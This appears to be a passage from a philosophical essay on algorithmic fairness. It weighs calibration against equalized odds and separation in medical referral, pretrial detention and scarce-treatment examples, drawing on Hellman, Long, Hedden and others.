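Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is relevant to what we should believe about a person, while error rates are relevant to what we should do, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In one of Hellman's examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after the mother finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. Since fairness usually concerns how we treat people, Hellman thinks calibration is poorly suited to measuring it.

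Hellman illustrates the alternative with an invented disease test for two groups, Greens and Blues. About three quarters of positive results are correct in both groups. But the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues. It clears 41% of healthy Greens and 92% of healthy Blues. Hellman compares the ratio of FPR to FNR, which is about 6.5 for Greens and 0.14 for Blues. A large difference in this ratio suggests that someone may regard false positives as less serious in one group than in the other.

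Two groups can have equal ratios but different error rates. If a model has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% in one group, and 20% and 40% in the other, the ratios are equal, but both error rates are twice as high in the second group. Hellman also accepts Corbett-Davies and Goel's point that error rates average over people with very different evidence, so unequal ratios are a reason to check the data and ask why the base rates differ, not proof of unequal treatment. This supports auditing error rates but not forcing them to be equal.

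Long gives a good reason to doubt that calibration concerns only belief. Miscalibration changes what happens to people whenever a decision-maker acts on the score. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone with a score of 8 or more is in effect using a lower risk threshold for black defendants.

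Hellman's remedy is to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the algorithm use race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people, and an algorithm that uses race can avoid penalising black defendants for it. An encoder trained to hide group membership among people with the same outcome would make it harder to adjust for such differences.

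### When injustice caused the difference in base rates

Base rates may be accurate and still reflect injustice. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for this reason makes no factual mistake, but it harms them again because someone else harmed them first. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. If a group has a high base rate because of poor schools or discrimination, using that base rate against its members may also compound injustice.

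Separation is a poor remedy for injustice that has raised a group's base rate, because it doesn't limit the effect of base rates on decisions. A perfect predictor of reoffending satisfies separation, but if injustice has raised one group's reoffending rate, a court that followed the predictor would detain more people from that group, in exact proportion to the increase. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* similarly warns that equalized odds can miss unfairness when group membership affects people's qualifications.

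Separation can even make things worse for the group with the higher base rate when the decision helps the people it selects. Suppose group 2 has more disease because it lives near a polluting factory. In the example with one normal feature, separation would raise the risk at which the hospital refers people in group 2 from 50% to 70%. In a similar example from Long, a government gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising FPRs would mean black defendants needed a higher risk than white defendants to get the money.

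Hedden would rather correct injustice through other policies than by changing a fair predictor. A charge for driving in a city at rush hour cuts traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city can keep the charge and lower taxes on the poor, instead of expecting one policy to solve both problems. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. Hedden admits that the second policy is sometimes politically impossible or outside the developer's control, and thinks there is then good reason to modify even a fair predictor. But the developer should aim at the harm itself. In a college admissions example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, several popular fairness criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one selected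 for diversity and preparation.

### Levelling down

In the earlier example with hard-to-read X-rays, equalized odds added 150 mistakes per 1,000 people in the group whose X-rays were easier to read and prevented none in the other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, argues that something has gone wrong when a fairness measure harms one group without helping the other.

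Egalitarians usually answer that equality is one value among several. Blinding everyone who can see would make people more equal, but it would be wrong because sight matters too. Similarly, equal error rates might have some value without justifying 150 mistakes that help nobody.

A more practical argument is that sharing the harm gives the better-served group a reason to demand better X-rays for everyone. This might work if its members know what is happening and have influence over the hospital. Meanwhile, the extra mistakes fall on patients who did not cause the problem, so the hospital would do better to commit to buying the scanner.

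The levelling-down objection is weaker when the groups differ only in prevalence, because separation then helps sick people in group 1 and healthy people in group 2. Someone who compares people by their true outcome can reasonably call this redistribution.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group. Suppose the hospital in the normal-feature example must detect at least 70% of sick people in each group. It already detects 84% in group 2, so it only has to lower the cut-off for group 1. The mean error rises from 11.4% to 12.6%, about half the increase that separation causes, and no sick person in group 2 loses a referral. If the hospital's main concern is that it misses most sick people in group 1, this is the better policy.

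### Does an invariant encoder treat similar people differently?

Many people want invariance so that a model won't treat patients differently because of their race or sex. But Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained for demographic parity often recognise group membership internally and then treat the groups differently. Class-conditional invariance can also require a model to do this, as the earlier example of severity showed.

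When only prevalence differs, the encoder can give patients with the same evidence of disease the same encoding. The accurate, group-aware model, by contrast, treats those patients differently. The objection to invariance is therefore serious only if people with the same label look different across groups. A hospital may not know whether they do if its labels don't record severity.

Adjusting thresholds raises the same issue more openly. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) discusses the morality of the method's group-specific and randomised thresholds. Small, Sokol and colleagues, in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object that randomising can treat similar people very differently. In the example with hard-to-read X-rays, a patient in group 1 just below the upper threshold has a 50% chance of referral, while a patient just above it is certain to get one. But an ordinary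 threshold creates a bigger jump, from 0% to 100%. The better objection to randomising is that the hospital ignores what it knows about which patients are more likely to be sick.

Separate thresholds do have one moral advantage over encoders, because patients and doctors can see the numbers and challenge them.

### Reasons that apply to decisions but not to scores

Nearly all the arguments for separation concern decisions. The healthy patient in group 2 complains about a needless referral, Hellman is concerned with action, and Loi and colleagues derive equalized odds by treating the decision as the benefit people should have equal chances of getting. None of these arguments gives the hospital a reason to stop calculating accurate risks. Petersen and colleagues likewise think equal error rates may be desirable, but that the ethical importance of separated scores is unclear.

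A moral argument for separated scores would have to show that the score itself can wrong someone. Hedden mentions philosophers who think that beliefs can wrong people. In 1995 the African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most black men at the club were staff, it seems wrong to infer that Franklin was. If so, a score that uses the base rate for a patient's race might wrong the patient even if nobody acts on it.

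This is an argument for ignoring group, which leads to a separated score only if people with the same outcome look alike in every group. It is also weak in medicine, where a patient may die because a doctor ignored a true difference in risk. The better reason to require a separated score or an invariant encoding is the practical one given earlier, that a data owner can't supervise buyers.

### Diagnosis

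In hospital referrals, either mistake harms the patient being assessed. Before the results arrive, patients don't know whether they are sick. If the threshold reflects how bad each mistake is for them, members of each group are better off with the threshold that suits their own group. By this measure, separation makes everyone's prospects worse. A healthy patient can regret a needless referral, but the hospital took that risk for the patient's own benefit.

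Under separation the hospital would also refuse to refer a patient in group 2 with a 60% risk, although it would refer a member of group 1 with a 25% risk. It would have to tell the patient that the refusal makes error rates more equal. This patient seems to have a stronger complaint than the healthy patient who was referred needlessly. If the recorded diagnoses are sound, separation isn't worth its cost here, and the hospital should base referrals on accurate risk estimates, with a minimum detection rate if it detects too few cases in one group. If doctors have failed to diagnose many cases in one group, this argument fails because the risk estimates are wrong.

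### Pretrial detention

The reasoning about diagnosis doesn't carry over to detention, because detained defendants lose their freedom whether or not the prediction is right, and the benefit of detaining the right people goes mostly to possible victims. A defendant therefore has little reason to prefer the most accurate rule for their group.

Equal FPRs have their strongest appeal when a court decides whom to detain. A defendant who would not reoffend has a claim to be free, and it is disturbing if that claim counts for less when the defendant is black. Equal FNRs are harder to justify, since no defendant can complain about being released by mistake. But a court could also equalise FPRs by detaining more white defendants who would not reoffend, which would help no black defendant. Anyone who cares about the claim to freedom should want the court to raise the risk threshold for detention and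 not to lower it for any group.

Long rejects even this limited demand. With calibrated scores, he argues, equal FPRs require a court to detain white defendants at scores where it would release black defendants. He says this is always necessary when base rates differ, but Reich and Vijaykumar's pooled scores are an exception. Long does accept a higher threshold for black defendants if detention does more harm to them and their communities. He also thinks a high FPR can itself do damage, for example when a neighbourhood loses many people who posed no danger. For COMPAS, these reasons could lead to much the same policy as a demand for equal FPRs.

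The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose view Hellman discusses, would also consider the effects on crime victims. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so detaining fewer black defendants may expose other black people to more crime. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the black and white people whom the algorithm scores. Huq seems right that a court choosing a policy can't ignore victims, but a harmless defendant can fairly object to being detained for the sake of their safety.

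An unequal FPR is therefore a good reason to examine the arrest data and the harm of detention, but it is not enough by itself to set the thresholds. It also doesn't settle whether a court may detain people for crimes they haven't committed. Long thinks abolishing most pretrial detention may be the fairest course.

### Rationing a scarce benefit

Equal chances are fair when a benefit is scarce and the people who qualify for it are known. Long imagines a caving trip with 120 places for 50 men and 100 women, all known to be short enough to go. A fair lottery leaves out 20% of each group. He denies that this supports equal error rates when nobody knows who qualifies. But the people who qualify still have equal claims, and the organiser can ask how a rule divides the places among them.

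Suppose a treatment helps only sick people and the hospital has 300 places. It uses the three kinds of X-ray, with 1,000 people in each group and base rates of 10% and 50%:

| | Highest risk first | Abnormal X-rays only, by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people treated, group 1 | 0 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Sick people treated, group 2 | 282 of 500 | 229 of 500 |
| Total sick people treated | 282 | 274 |

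If the hospital treats the people with the highest risk first, it starts with people in group 2 who have abnormal X-rays (96% risk), then fills the remaining places with people in group 2 who have doubtful X-rays (79%). People in group 1 with abnormal X-rays have a risk of only 74%, so nobody in group 1 gets treatment. The lottery among everyone with an abnormal X-ray satisfies separation exactly and gives sick people in both groups a 46% chance of treatment, but it treats about seven fewer sick people in total than treating by risk does.

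Separation is much easier to defend here than in diagnosis. Long cites the philosopher John Broome's distinction between satisfying as many claims as possible and satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If every sick person has an equally strong claim, a rule that excludes all 100 sick people in group 1 is hard to defend when including them means giving up so little. Healthy people have no claim to the treatment, so the claim is to an equal TPR, which the hospital can provide without changing the predicted risks.

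However, the lottery treats 46 more sick people in group 1 by treating 53 fewer in group 2. If group 2 has more disease because of a polluting factory, its members could reasonably object to giving up treatment so that the two groups have equal chances. The hospital would then have a good reason to give group 2 more of the places.
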